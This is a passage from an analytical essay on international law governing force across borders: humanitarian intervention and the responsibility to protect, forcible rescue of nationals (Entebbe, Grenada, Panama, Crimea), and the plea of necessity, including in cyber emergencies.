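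Earlier state practice gave little support to the supposed right to use force against mass atrocities. India's invasion of East Pakistan in 1971 ended mass killing there, Vietnam drove out the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, and Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979. All three states justified their invasions mainly as self-defence. These cases show that an invasion can stop atrocities, but a right under customary international law also requires states to believe that the law permits what they are doing.

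### From six criteria to two paragraphs

Kofi Annan asked governments how they would respond to another Rwanda or Srebrenica if humanitarian intervention was unacceptable. In response, Canada set up the 12-member International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty. The commission's report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), proposed to stop debating the rights of intervening states and to start from the duty owed to people in danger. It argued that sovereignty includes a responsibility to protect the population. If a state is "unwilling or unable" to do so, the report argued, the responsibility passes to other states, which should try to prevent atrocities, react to them and help the country rebuild.

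The commission set six criteria for military action. Four years later, world leaders put a shorter version into paragraphs 138 and 139 of the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005):

| Criterion | The commission in 2001 | The summit in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, actual or imminent, including deaths from neglect or state collapse | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity |
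| Right intention | The main purpose must be to halt or avert suffering | Not included |
| Last resort | There must be reasonable grounds to think lesser measures would fail | Peaceful means must be inadequate |
| Proportional means | The operation must be the minimum needed in scale, duration and intensity | Not included |
| Reasonable prospects | Action must have a reasonable chance of success and be unlikely to do more harm than inaction | Not included |
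| Right authority | The Security Council first, with other options if it fails | The Security Council |

The commission wanted the permanent members not to use their vetoes in such cases unless their vital interests were involved. If the Council still failed to act, the General Assembly could take up the matter, or a regional organisation could intervene and seek the Council's authorisation afterwards. The commission also warned that if the Council ignored a terrible crisis, concerned states "may not rule out other means", but it did not claim that such action would be lawful.

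The summit kept the central idea that a state is responsible for protecting its population, but it left out the limits on the veto and the alternatives to the Council. It also made action harder to start by requiring that national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect people. Governments said they were "prepared" to act "on a case-by-case basis", which doesn't commit them to act in any particular case.

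The 2005 text also gave the Council more freedom by leaving out the criteria for right intention, proportional means and reasonable prospects. The Council can still write limits into a resolution, but the text doesn't require any, and this soon mattered in Libya.

### Libya

In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters in Libya, and an armed revolt spread. By mid-March his army was approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and he promised to show "no mercy" to those who resisted. The Arab League asked for a no-fly zone. On 17 March the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by 10 votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. It authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack, but excluded a foreign occupation force.

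Air strikes stopped the advance on Benghazi within days. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO had to continue its operations while he remained in power. France supplied weapons to rebels, and NATO kept bombing as the rebels advanced. The rebels took Tripoli in August. In October NATO aircraft struck a convoy in which Gaddafi was fleeing, and rebels caught and killed him.

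NATO governments argued that civilians would be in danger as long as Gaddafi commanded an army. This was plausible while his forces were shelling the city of Misrata, but much less so by October, when the rebels were besieging his supporters in Sirte. The resolution authorised the protection of civilians, and the 2001 commission had advised that the aim should be "protection of a population, not defeat of a state".

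Barack Obama said that waiting one more day to intervene in Libya could have led to a massacre in Benghazi. Alan Kuperman, an American political scientist, argued in 2013 that the Libyan government had been about to win a war that had killed roughly 1,000 people. He estimated that NATO's intervention made the war about six times longer and increased the death toll at least sevenfold. His estimate assumes that Gaddafi's troops would not have massacred civilians in Benghazi, partly because they had not done so in other towns they recaptured. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the British government had overstated the threat to civilians. Supporters of the intervention point to Syria, where the government stayed in power and the war killed hundreds of thousands. The dispute can't be settled because nobody knows what would have happened in Benghazi without the intervention.

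In November 2011 Brazil proposed a "responsibility while protecting", under which states would exhaust peaceful means before using force, stay within the Council's mandate and do no more harm than they prevented. The Council would also monitor how states carried out its resolutions. Western governments feared that a fixed sequence of steps would delay urgent action, and Brazil later softened this requirement. The monitoring proposal addressed the main complaint about Libya, but the Council never adopted it as a general rule.

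### The British case for acting without the Council

Britain has made the strongest official case for unauthorised intervention. In 2013 the UK government said that it could use force over chemical weapons in Syria if the Security Council was blocked, but parliament voted against military action. In April 2018 Britain, the United States and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites after an attack on the town of Douma. The UK government's *Syria action* (2018) set three conditions for a lawful humanitarian intervention:

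- There must be convincing evidence, which the international community as a whole generally accepts, of extreme and urgent humanitarian distress on a large scale.
- It must be objectively clear that there is no practicable alternative to force if lives are to be saved.
- The force must be necessary and proportionate to the relief of suffering, and strictly limited in time and scope to that aim.

The government argued that Syria would probably use chemical weapons again, and that vetoes, sanctions and an earlier American strike had left no alternative.

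Dapo Akande, a professor of international law at Oxford, rejected this position in *The Legality of the UK's Air Strikes on the Assad Government* (2018), an opinion for Tom Watson, then deputy leader of the opposition Labour Party. Akande found that only a handful of states, including Belgium and Denmark, accepted a right of humanitarian intervention. The United States and France had not claimed one. He also cited the ICJ's statement in *Nicaragua* that force was not an appropriate way to ensure respect for human rights, and argued that the 2005 summit text reserves force against atrocities to the Security Council.

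Akande also argued that custom can't override the Charter's ban on force, because the ban is a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may not depart. This argument is less decisive than his evidence about states' views, because the ban already has exceptions and Britain could reply that it was describing the ban's limits, not overriding it. But that reading would need general agreement among the Charter's parties, and the Group of 77's statement shows there is none.

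The 2018 strikes also fit Britain's own conditions poorly. The first condition requires generally accepted evidence, but Akande points out that the three allies attacked before international inspectors could reach Douma. By the UK government's figures, the three chemical attacks it listed had killed about 950 people, in a war that had killed more than 400,000. A strike on chemical weapons could prevent only a small part of that suffering. Britain could answer that a limited intervention is easier to keep proportionate, and that these weapons might have killed many more people if nobody had responded.

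### Iran's protesters

Humanitarian arguments for force came up again before the United States attacked Iran in February 2026. Iranian forces had killed protesters during a crackdown that peaked in January. D'Alessandra cites monitors' reports of more than 7,000 deaths, and perhaps as many as 30,000. President Trump promised the protesters that help was on its way, but the official American legal case for the attack relied on self-defence.

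The worst killing had ended about a month before the bombing began, which counts against the humanitarian explanation. The time needed to move forces may explain some of the delay, and the repression continued. But D’Alessandra notes that American concern for the protesters soon gave way to pressure over Iran's nuclear programme. She thinks that if the killings influenced Trump at all, he more likely meant to punish Iran than to protect anyone, and punishment is not a lawful reason for force. The operation would probably fail the 2001 test of right intention, which allows mixed motives but requires protection to be the main one.

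### After Syria, Sudan and Gaza

In October 2011, Russia and China vetoed the first draft resolution condemning Syria's crackdown, and Russia's ambassador cited what NATO had done in Libya. But Syria was a Russian ally that hosted a Russian naval base, so Russia had reason to protect it anyway.

Sudan's army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. In 2024 a UN fact-finding mission called for an independent force to protect civilians, but none arrived. That November, Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution on protecting civilians that the other 14 members supported. In October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces captured the city of El Fasher after a long siege and killed large numbers of civilians.

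In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. The United States had repeatedly vetoed Security Council resolutions calling for a ceasefire. The Council authorised a stabilisation force for Gaza that November, but only after Israel and Hamas had agreed to a ceasefire, and the force has no mandate to protect Palestinians by fighting Israel.

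Governments have not abandoned the responsibility to protect. In 2021 the General Assembly voted by 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to discuss it every year. The United Nations' *Key documents on the Responsibility to Protect* lists a 2025 report by the Secretary-General marking 20 years of the commitment. Diplomats can still cite the commitment when they demand investigations, sanctions and aid. But since 2011 the Security Council has not authorised force against a government to stop it from killing its people.

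### Does a murderous government lose its protection?

The best moral argument for intervention is that a state's rights exist to benefit its people, so a government slaughtering them can hardly claim to be protecting their independence. Paragraph 138 supports part of this argument, because in it governments accepted that how they treat their own populations is not purely an internal matter.

But even if a government has lost its moral claim to be left alone, its people still have one. They will suffer most from a foreign bombing campaign, and they may want rescue but not an occupation or a government chosen by foreigners. One government's guilt also doesn't determine which other government should act. The 2001 commission tried to address this by asking that intervention have clear support from the victims and from regional opinion. This requirement is sensible but hard to test during a massacre.

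Opponents of an exception for humanitarian intervention worry most that states would abuse it. D'Alessandra gives the example of Russia's baseless claim in 2022 that Ukraine was committing genocide against Russian speakers. Supporters can reply that the strict rule did not stop Russia, which invaded even though most states reject humanitarian intervention. But the rule did make the invasion easier to condemn, because other governments could call it unlawful without first disproving the genocide claim. If the exception existed, governments would have to argue about whether each such claim was true while the invasion was under way.

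A right to intervene might also encourage armed groups to provoke a government in the hope that its reprisals would bring foreign help. The 2001 commission asked whether this had happened in Kosovo. Kuperman has made a similar argument about rebels elsewhere, but the hope of foreign help is hard to separate from the ordinary reasons people rebel against an abusive state.

The objection that states intervene selectively is weaker. NATO's failure to help people in one country doesn't make it wrong to help people in another. But if states rescue only their enemies' victims, others have reason to doubt that rescue is their main purpose. A wider right to intervene would do little to reduce this selectivity, since no state is likely to invade a nuclear power to protect that power's citizens.

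It would not necessarily have helped in Rwanda either, where about 800,000 people died in 1994. UN troops were already in the country with the government's consent when the genocide began, and the Council responded by withdrawing most of them. When France offered to send a force in June, after most of the killing was over, the Council authorised it.

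## May a state enter another country to rescue its own nationals?

In April 1994, days after the genocide in Rwanda began, French and Belgian troops flew into Kigali, evacuated foreigners and left. Governments have often been more willing to send soldiers to rescue their own citizens than anyone else's, and some claim a legal right to carry out such rescues even if the host government refuses. This claimed right is narrower than a right of humanitarian intervention because it mainly covers the rescuing state's own nationals and ends once they are safe.

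Supporters usually rely on three conditions from Sir Humphrey Waldock, a British jurist, which *Use of Military Force* quotes:

- there must be an imminent threat of injury to nationals;
- the local authorities must have failed to protect them or be unable to;
- the rescuers must do only what is needed to protect them from injury.

For example, a state could fly its citizens out if rioters had trapped them in a hotel, but it could not stay to police the city or replace the government that had let the riot happen.

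### Ninety minutes at Entebbe

On 27 June 1976, hijackers seized an Air France airliner soon after it left Athens on its way from Tel Aviv to Paris. Beyerlin (1977), in *Die israelische Befreiungsaktion von Entebbe in völkerrechtlicher Sicht*, counts four hijackers and 260 passengers and crew. The aircraft refuelled in Libya and landed the next day at Entebbe, in Uganda. The hijackers, who belonged to a Palestinian group, demanded the release of 53 prisoners from jails in Israel and four other countries. They released 47 hostages on 30 June and another 100 the next day. They kept the Israelis and the French crew, and moved their deadline to 4 July.

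Uganda and Israel later gave the UN Security Council opposite accounts of Uganda's conduct (*Security Council Official Records*, 1976). Uganda's foreign minister said that President Idi Amin had let the aircraft land because it had only 15 minutes of fuel left. He said the hijackers had made Ugandan troops stay 200 metres from the terminal while Amin negotiated the releases. Israel's ambassador, Chaim Herzog, said Amin had embraced the hijackers, and that Ugandan soldiers had guarded the hostages and given the hijackers sub-machine guns.

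France had asked Uganda to allow the landing, so Uganda's permission was not evidence of a plot. But Beyerlin reports that five more militants joined the hijackers at Entebbe. By Uganda's own account, its security forces were already in position, so it is hard to see how the new militants got in without permission.

Israel's cabinet had agreed to release prisoners if it had no other way to save the hostages. According to Herzog, the hijackers then raised their demands and refused to make the exchange outside Uganda. On the night of 3–4 July, about 100 Israeli commandos landed at Entebbe, stormed the terminal and flew the hostages out after 90 minutes on the ground. Three hostages, an Israeli officer, seven hijackers and, by some counts, 45 Ugandan soldiers died. Ugandan agents later murdered a fourth hostage, 75-year-old Dora Bloch, who was in hospital in Kampala during the raid.

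The raid met Waldock's first condition, since the deadline was hours away, and probably the second. The third is less clear, because the commandos also destroyed Ugandan military aircraft on the ground. Israel could say that the aircraft might have shot down its slow transport planes on the way home.

### A debate without a resolution

African leaders called the raid aggression in the Organization of African Unity's *Resolution on Israel Aggression Against Uganda* (1976) and took the matter to the UN Security Council. William Scranton, the American ambassador, told the Council that Israel had committed a "temporary breach" of Uganda's territorial integrity, which the UN Charter would normally forbid. He defended the breach under a "well established right" to use limited force to protect nationals when the host state is unwilling or unable to protect them. He also argued that Israel did not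 have to meet the hijackers' demands instead, because no state has to free convicted prisoners to save hostages.

Mauritania's ambassador, speaking for the African states, asked whether the United States, France or Britain would have accepted such a raid if the aircraft had landed on their territory. Uganda warned that few states would help hijacking victims in future if helping exposed them to attack. Cuba called the supposed right a "traditional excuse" that imperialists had used in Latin America. The Daily Monitor's *How the world took sides in Uganda vs Israel face-off* reports that Sweden called the raid an infringement but declined to condemn it.

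Benin, Libya and Tanzania drafted a resolution condemning Israel but did not ask for a vote on it. Britain and the United States proposed another, which condemned hijacking and reaffirmed respect for territorial integrity without mentioning Israel's breach. Six members of the UN Security Council voted for this draft, two abstained and seven did not take part, so it did not get enough votes to pass. The Council never ruled on whether the raid was lawful.

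### Mogadishu and Tehran

In October 1977, four Palestinian hijackers took a Lufthansa airliner to Mogadishu, the capital of Somalia. The Somali government gave West Germany permission to send in a police commando unit. Somali soldiers lit a fire in front of the aircraft as a distraction, and the unit freed all 86 remaining hostages. Because Somalia had consented, the operation did not violate its territorial integrity, and West Germany did not need to invoke a right of rescue. *The Israelis in Entebbe* (Umozurike, 1979) recounts that a year earlier Somalia's representative had called Israel's raid on Uganda a "naked act of aggression".

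The United States had no hope of Iran's consent in April 1980, when it tried to free the diplomats whom militants had seized at its embassy in Tehran. It abandoned the mission after several helicopters broke down, and eight servicemen died when two aircraft collided in the desert. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence.

The ICJ was then preparing its judgment in the United States' case against Iran over the embassy, and had already ordered both countries not to make the situation worse. The court said in its judgment that an operation of this kind tended to "undermine respect for the judicial process", but it declined to decide whether the rescue attempt was lawful. Two judges, Morozov and Tarazi, rejected the American claim of self-defence.

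### When the troops stay

The United States invaded Grenada on 25 October 1983, six days after soldiers executed the prime minister, Maurice Bishop. About 1,000 Americans were on the island, many of them medical students, and the US government said they were in danger. It also cited requests from neighbouring states and from Grenada's governor-general. Nobody had harmed the students, although the new military rulers had imposed a curfew and threatened to shoot anyone who broke it. American troops evacuated the students within days, but they also overthrew the government.

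In December 1989, Panamanian soldiers shot dead an American officer at a roadblock. Four days later the United States invaded Panama. President George H. W. Bush said he wanted to protect the 35,000 Americans there, but also to defend democracy, fight drug trafficking and safeguard the Panama Canal treaty. The invasion removed Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, whom American officials took to Florida for trial. Waldock's conditions could at most have justified protecting the Americans. They gave no right to install a new government, even though Panamanians had voted for its leader in an election Noriega annulled.

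### Creating nationals to protect

States largely decide who their nationals are, so a government that wants to intervene in a neighbouring country can first give its nationality to people there. From 2002 Russia gave passports to most inhabitants of South Ossetia and Abkhazia, two regions that had broken away from Georgia. In August 2008 Georgia attacked South Ossetia's capital, and Russia sent in its army, saying it was defending its citizens and its peacekeepers. Russian forces advanced well beyond South Ossetia. Russia then recognised both regions as independent, and its troops are still there.

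An inquiry for the European Union, led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini, concluded in 2009 that Georgia's attack had been unjustified. The inquiry accepted that Russia could defend its peacekeepers, but not that Russia could invade the rest of Georgia. It also found that most people with new Russian passports were not Russian nationals under international law, so Russia could not rely on a right to protect them.

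In late February 2014, Russian soldiers without insignia began seizing Crimea from Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin then asked the upper house of Russia's parliament for permission to use force, citing a threat to Russian citizens, "compatriots" and military personnel. "Compatriots" can include people without Russian nationality, so Putin stretched the claim even further than Russia had with passports in Georgia. An envoy from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe visited in early March and found no evidence of violence or threats against Russian speakers. Russia annexed Crimea that month and gave its residents passports afterwards.

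*The Protection of Nationals Abroad* credits these two conflicts with reviving the debate about rescue. Waldock's first condition would have ruled out the Crimean operation, but people in South Ossetia were in danger. A rescue rule therefore also needs a test of who counts as a national, and the ICJ's 1955 *Nottebohm* judgment suggests one. The court allowed Guatemala to disregard the nationality that Liechtenstein had given a long-standing resident of Guatemala, because he had hardly any ties to Liechtenstein. By the same reasoning, other states could ignore passports that a government hands out in bulk across a border.

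### What could make a rescue lawful?

The usual argument for rescue is that an attack on citizens abroad is an attack on their state. Scranton said the right of rescue came from self-defence, and supporters think the older customary right of self-defence, which Article 51 may preserve, also covered nationals. But a few gunmen holding tourists would hardly amount to an armed attack on a state under the test in *Nicaragua*. The argument is stronger when the target is an embassy or a garrison, because these represent the state directly.

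Another theory treats rescue as a separate customary right, so the rescuing state would not have to show an armed attack. Herzog quoted Max Huber, a Swiss judge who wrote in a 1925 arbitration that protecting nationals could sometimes take precedence over territorial sovereignty. Huber wrote before the Charter, so anyone relying on him has to explain how the right survived Article 2(4). Some supporters answer that a brief incursion leaves territorial integrity intact, but the Charter's drafting history undermines this argument.

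Rescues may also be unlawful, with other states tolerating some of them. This view best fits Sweden's position on Entebbe. It preserves the ban on force, and in principle the host could still claim compensation, as Uganda did. But a government has to order a rescue before it knows whether other states will tolerate it, and tolerated breaches may become precedents for larger ones. A government could also plead necessity.

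### Dugard's draft article

In 2000 John Dugard, a South African lawyer, reported to the UN's International Law Commission on diplomatic protection, the process by which a state takes up the case of a citizen whom another state has injured. He proposed a written rule that would ban force as a means of diplomatic protection except to rescue nationals. His conditions resembled Waldock's, but the state would first have to try peaceful means, and its troops would have to leave as soon as the nationals were safe. A threat to the nationals' property would not justify force. Dugard used Entebbe as his model.

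He argued that states would go on rescuing their nationals whatever the Commission wrote, and that recognising a limited right would make it harder for governments to claim a broader one. He also relied on the failure of courts and UN bodies to condemn such operations. But the United States vetoed Security Council resolutions on Grenada and Panama, and the General Assembly deplored both invasions.

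The International Law Commission (2000) rejected the article. Some members thought any rule permitting force was dangerous and that self-defence could not cover nationals abroad. Others, including some who thought Dugard was right about the law, said force had no place in a text on diplomatic protection. Dugard noted that most members had taken no firm position on what the Charter allowed, so the rejection is weak evidence that rescue is unlawful. According to a United Nations record, one delegation in the General Assembly's legal committee supported deleting the article because it wanted no exceptions that might cast doubt on Article 2(4).

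Tom Ruys, a Belgian international lawyer, reviewed state practice in *The 'Protection of Nationals' Doctrine Revisited* (2008) and found governments too divided to have created a customary right to rescue nationals by force. He also considered evacuations from countries in turmoil, which often have the host state's consent and seldom provoke the objections that invasions do.

### Why short rescues draw less protest

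The rescues and invasions differ in what the troops did after reaching the people they said they had come to protect:

| Operation | How long troops stayed | Effect on the host | UN reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entebbe, 1976 | 90 minutes | Same government and territory | No resolution |
| Grenada, 1983 | Combat troops for about seven weeks | Government overthrown | General Assembly deplored the invasion, 108 to 9 |
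| Panama, 1989 | Invasion force for about eight weeks | Government overthrown | General Assembly deplored the invasion, 75 to 20 |
| Georgia, 2008 | Still in two regions | Lost control of both regions | No resolution condemning the invasion |
| Crimea, 2014 | Still there | Territory annexed | General Assembly rejected the referendum on joining Russia, 100 to 11 |

*Forcible Protection of Nationals Abroad* describes a rescue in its purest form as lasting no longer than the evacuation. This makes the stated purpose easier to check, because once the aircraft have left with the hostages, other governments can see that the rescuers have taken no land and installed no new leader. If the troops stay, other governments have to rely on the intervening state's word about its motives. A quick withdrawal also gives the host less reason to fight back. Politics matters too, since few Western governments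 wanted to defend Amin, and Russia could have vetoed any Security Council resolution on Georgia.

Evacuations from Libya in February 2011 show how far this tolerance extends. British military aircraft landed in the desert without the Libyan government's permission and flew out about 150 people, mostly oil workers. Other governments hardly objected. But when a Dutch navy helicopter landed near Sirte to collect two people, Libyan forces captured its crew of three, accused the Netherlands of violating Libyan airspace, and held them for almost two weeks.

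## Can an emergency excuse breaching another state's rights?

A state that pleads necessity accepts that it didn't keep an obligation, but argues that an emergency left it no other choice. This differs from acting in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, where the state claims a right to act and so denies breaking any rule. The plea is also separate from the requirement that self-defence be necessary.

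A state that pleads necessity is like a walker who breaks into a locked mountain hut during a snowstorm. She may shelter until the storm passes, but unlike a hotel guest, she gains no right to the hut and may have to pay for the door. The ICJ drew a similar distinction in 1997, in a dispute over dams on the Danube. It said that a successful plea of necessity would free Hungary from responsibility for breaching its treaty, but would not mean that Hungary had kept the treaty or that the treaty had stopped binding it. Lawyers still debate whether necessity is an excuse, because the Articles on State Responsibility list it among the circumstances that preclude "wrongfulness", which suggests that the act isn't wrong.

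### The conditions in Article 25

The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces the text of Article 25, which says that a state may not plead necessity unless it meets strict conditions:

- The act must protect an "essential interest". The state's survival need not be at stake, and a safe water supply can be enough.
- The interest must face a "grave and imminent peril".
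- The act must be "the only way" to protect that interest. A lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it costs more.
- The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state whose rights it breaches, or of the international community. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes the defence as covering a breach of a duty owed to a "less imperilled State".
- The state must not have contributed to the emergency. The International Law Commission's commentary requires a substantial contribution, so a minor lapse doesn't defeat the plea.

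A state must meet all of these conditions, and the ICJ has held that the state is not the sole judge of whether it has met them. It also can't plead necessity if the obligation it breached excludes that plea, as many rules on the conduct of war do.

Article 26 bars the plea for breaches of peremptory norms, so no emergency excuses genocide or torture. Article 27 requires the state to comply with its obligation again once the emergency ends, and leaves open whether the state must compensate others for material losses.

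### Bombing the *Torrey Canyon*

On 18 March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker carrying nearly 120,000 tons of crude oil, hit a reef off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. Oil spread towards the English coast. After salvage crews failed to refloat the ship, British aircraft bombed the wreck from 28 March to burn the remaining oil.

The case fits Article 25 well. Oil was already threatening the coast, Britain had tried other methods, and Liberia had little interest in preserving a broken ship. But at the time Britain said only that the danger was extreme and that everything else had failed, and offered no legal justification. No state protested, and in 1969 governments agreed a treaty on intervening against oil pollution at sea.

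The bombing is a limited precedent for crossing a border. The wreck lay on the high seas and its owners had given it up, so Britain did not enter another state's territory or override anyone who wanted to save the ship.

### Hungary and the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams on the Danube, with a power plant at Gabčíkovo, in what is now Slovakia, and a dam at Nagymaros, in Hungary. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. It pleaded "ecological necessity", arguing that the project would damage wetlands and the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

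The ICJ accepted that protecting this environment was an essential interest, but it rejected the plea. The Hungarian Academy of Sciences had said that it didn't know enough about the risks, and the court held that uncertainty alone could not establish a peril. The court explained that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Hungary could also have put gravel into the river to counter erosion, or purified river water for Budapest, even though this would have cost more.

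The court added that even if there was an emergency, Hungary had helped to bring it about. Hungary had signed the treaty after extensive studies, and only three months before suspending the work, it had asked to speed it up. This part of the judgment is severe, since a government may discover a real danger in a project it once supported, but Hungary would have lost even without this finding.

### When the other state did wrong first

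Czechoslovakia had a different argument. Hungary had already breached the treaty, so Czechoslovakia could take countermeasures, which are non-forcible breaches that a state may commit in response to a wrong against it. The injured state must first ask the wrongdoer to stop. Its countermeasures must breach only obligations owed to the wrongdoer, be proportionate to the injury, and be reversible as far as possible.

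In October 1992 Czechoslovakia dammed the Danube on its own territory and diverted between 80 and 90 per cent of the water for its own benefit. Slovakia, which inherited the dispute, told the ICJ that the diversion could be justified as a countermeasure. The court agreed that Hungary had acted unlawfully and that Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked it to resume work, but held that taking so much of a shared river was disproportionate.

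Necessity does not require the other state to have done anything wrong, so an innocent state may be harmed. For this reason, necessity has some conditions that countermeasures lack, most importantly that there is no other way to deal with the emergency.

### One crisis, opposite results

Argentina's economy collapsed at the end of 2001. Dozens of people died in riots, the president resigned, and the government defaulted on its debts. In January 2002 it ended the peso's link to the dollar and froze gas companies' tariffs after converting them from dollars to pesos. American investors claimed that these measures breached a 1991 investment treaty, and Argentina pleaded necessity.

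The tribunal hearing the claim by CMS, an American energy company, rejected the plea in 2005 and awarded the company $133.2 million. It considered the crisis severe but short of total collapse, noted that economists had suggested alternatives, and found that Argentina's policies had contributed substantially to the crisis.

In 2006 the tribunal hearing a similar claim by LG&E, another American company, found Argentina not liable for its measures between December 2001 and April 2003. It saw no serious evidence that Argentina had contributed to the crisis, and thought that only a sweeping economic programme could have dealt with it. The Brazilian jurist Francisco Rezek sat on both three-member tribunals.

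Part of the disagreement comes from how each tribunal described the act. The government clearly had alternatives to freezing these particular tariffs, but it may have had no alternative to some sort of emergency programme. If tribunals describe the act very narrowly, almost no government can prove that it was the only way. A very broad description would excuse almost anything in the government's programme.

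The treaty also had its own exception, for measures needed to maintain public order or protect essential security interests. The LG&E tribunal relied mainly on this exception and used Article 25 as support. In 2007 a review committee criticised the CMS tribunal for treating the exception and Article 25 as the same. If the exception applied, Argentina hadn't breached the treaty and needed no excuse. But the committee had limited powers, and it left the award to CMS in place.

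The tribunals also disagreed about compensation, which Article 27 doesn't settle. The CMS tribunal said a successful plea would not remove the duty to compensate investors, while the LG&E tribunal made investors bear their losses from the emergency period.

### Can necessity excuse force?

If the whole ban on force is peremptory, as Akande argues, Article 26 rules out a plea of necessity for any use of force. Some lawyers believe that only the ban on aggression is peremptory, which could allow the plea to excuse a small incursion. The International Law Commission discussed this possibility in 1980 and left it open. In its 2001 commentary, the Commission said that Article 25 does not cover forcible humanitarian intervention.

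When Yugoslavia sued Belgium at the ICJ in 1999 over NATO's bombing, Belgium claimed a right to intervene and, as a fallback, pleaded necessity. The court later dismissed the case because it lacked jurisdiction, so it never ruled on either argument.

The case against allowing the plea is stronger. The Charter's drafters had already decided which emergencies permit force. If necessity could excuse force in other emergencies, a government that couldn't prove an armed attack would describe the same threat as a grave peril. So a government that feared a rival would lose control of an AI project couldn't plead necessity to excuse a missile strike on the rival's data centre. If it instead used a cyber operation that didn't amount to force, it would still need better proof of the danger than Hungary had.

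The plea can still cover non-forcible crossings. Suppose army engineers enter a neighbouring country without its permission and open the gates of a failing dam to stop it from collapsing and flooding a town downstream in their own country. They violate the neighbour's sovereignty but use no violence against it, so their government could plead necessity.

### What governments say about cyber emergencies

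Schaller (2017) observed in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* that the plea of necessity had attracted little attention as a response to cyber incidents. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* collects statements that eight governments have made since 2019. All accept that the plea could apply, although France says only that it doesn't rule it out, and Sweden expects it to be available "only rarely".

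In the most detailed statements, the plea covers more than physical damage. The Netherlands counts electricity, water and banking among a state's essential interests, and says that losing almost the entire internet might be grave enough, though mere inconvenience would not be. The Netherlands and Germany would let a state act before it knows who is behind an attack. Norway goes furthest in excusing action that affects innocent states. It says a victim may, under certain conditions, disrupt an attack that uses infrastructure in a third country, even if this violates that country's sovereignty.

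Japan could regularly rely on the necessity argument, because a 2025 law allows its police and armed forces to enter computers used in serious cyberattacks, including computers abroad, and disable malicious programs on them. The Cabinet Secretariat's *アクセス・無害化* ("Access and Neutralisation"), a draft text for the government's expert panel, calls necessity easier to invoke in practice than countermeasures, because a state taking countermeasures must prove that the other state wronged it first and that its own response is proportionate.

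Under the safeguards described in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025), an independent commission must normally approve an operation in advance, though in an emergency officials may notify it afterwards. Officials must also consult the foreign minister before acting on foreign systems. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law*, the new powers were expected to be in use within a year and a half.

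Necessity may be easier to invoke than countermeasures, but it is still hard to prove. Kurosaki calls the plea "narrow and contested" and doubts that a hidden flaw in an AI system would count as a grave and imminent peril. In *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a paper for Japan's defence research institute, 山口 (Yamaguchi, 2025) considers malicious code that nobody has yet activated. Yamaguchi thinks the peril is probably not imminent if the victim knows neither what would trigger the code nor what harm it would do. He would accept imminence if the code was in regular contact with the attacker's server, so that an attack could begin at any moment. That is generous to the victim, because the ability to attack at any moment doesn't show that an attack is coming, and the ICJ said that imminence means far more than possibility.

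### A server in a third country

Suppose malicious code is spreading through 40 hospitals in State A and shutting down intensive-care equipment. It takes its instructions from a rented server in State C, whose government knows nothing about it. Nothing else runs on the server. State A's automated defence system blocks the traffic, but the code keeps finding new routes. Equipment in the remaining wards will fail within 20 minutes, too soon for anyone in State C to help. The defence system disables the server for six hours, until technicians have cleaned the hospitals' computers.

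This would breach State C's sovereignty under most governments' positions on network intrusion. State A can't call it a countermeasure, because State C has done nothing wrong, but it can plead necessity for its system's actions. Patients' lives are an essential interest, the attack is under way, and State A has tried blocking it. State C suffers little harm, and State A had kept its hospitals' software up to date. The plea should succeed, although no international court appears to have decided a case like this.

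Changing one fact at a time shows how easily it could fail:

| Changed fact | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attack disables museum ticket machines | Fails | No essential interest is at stake |
| The code is dormant and nobody knows what it does | Fails | The peril isn't imminent |
| The hospitals could switch to a slower backup network | Fails | Disabling the server isn't the only way |
| State C's ambulance service relies on the server | Fails | The act seriously impairs State C's essential interest |
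| State A left a known flaw unrepaired for a year | Uncertain | State A may have contributed substantially |
| The operation starts a fire that kills people in State C | Probably fails | It may be a use of force |
| State A keeps the server disabled for a month | Fails after the attack ends | State A must resume compliance |

The unrepaired flaw is hard to judge. Yamaguchi notes that a state need not be blameless, but expects it to be criticized if an available repair would probably have prevented the attack. Under a strict approach, patients would suffer for a health ministry's neglect, while under a lenient one, State C would bear the consequences.

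The time available also matters, because State A would have to contact State C first if the wards had five hours left. A defence system that always disabled the server at once would therefore act unlawfully in cases where there was time to make contact. Yamaguchi recommends planning which steps come before such an operation, and testing its effects. He cites an FBI operation against malicious code on routers in the United States, in which the agency first tested its commands on the affected makes of router.

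The case is harder still if a faulty software update caused the hospital failures and State C's server was harmless. The Czech Republic's position might excuse an honest mistake, because it requires clear evidence of the peril, judged by what was reasonably available at the time. The ICJ required a peril that objectively existed, and here there was none for the act to avert. The ICJ's approach is fairer to State C, which would otherwise bear the consequences of an error in a system it neither built nor controlled. Even if a court excused the mistake, State C could still seek compensation under Article 27.

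## Do states respect borders in practice?

Rules about borders make a poor model if states ignore them. Political scientists have tested whether they do by studying cases in which powerful states controlled what happened inside weaker ones, and by counting how often states take one another's land. The cases make the rules look weak, while the counts suggest that something changed after 1945.

### Organized hypocrisy

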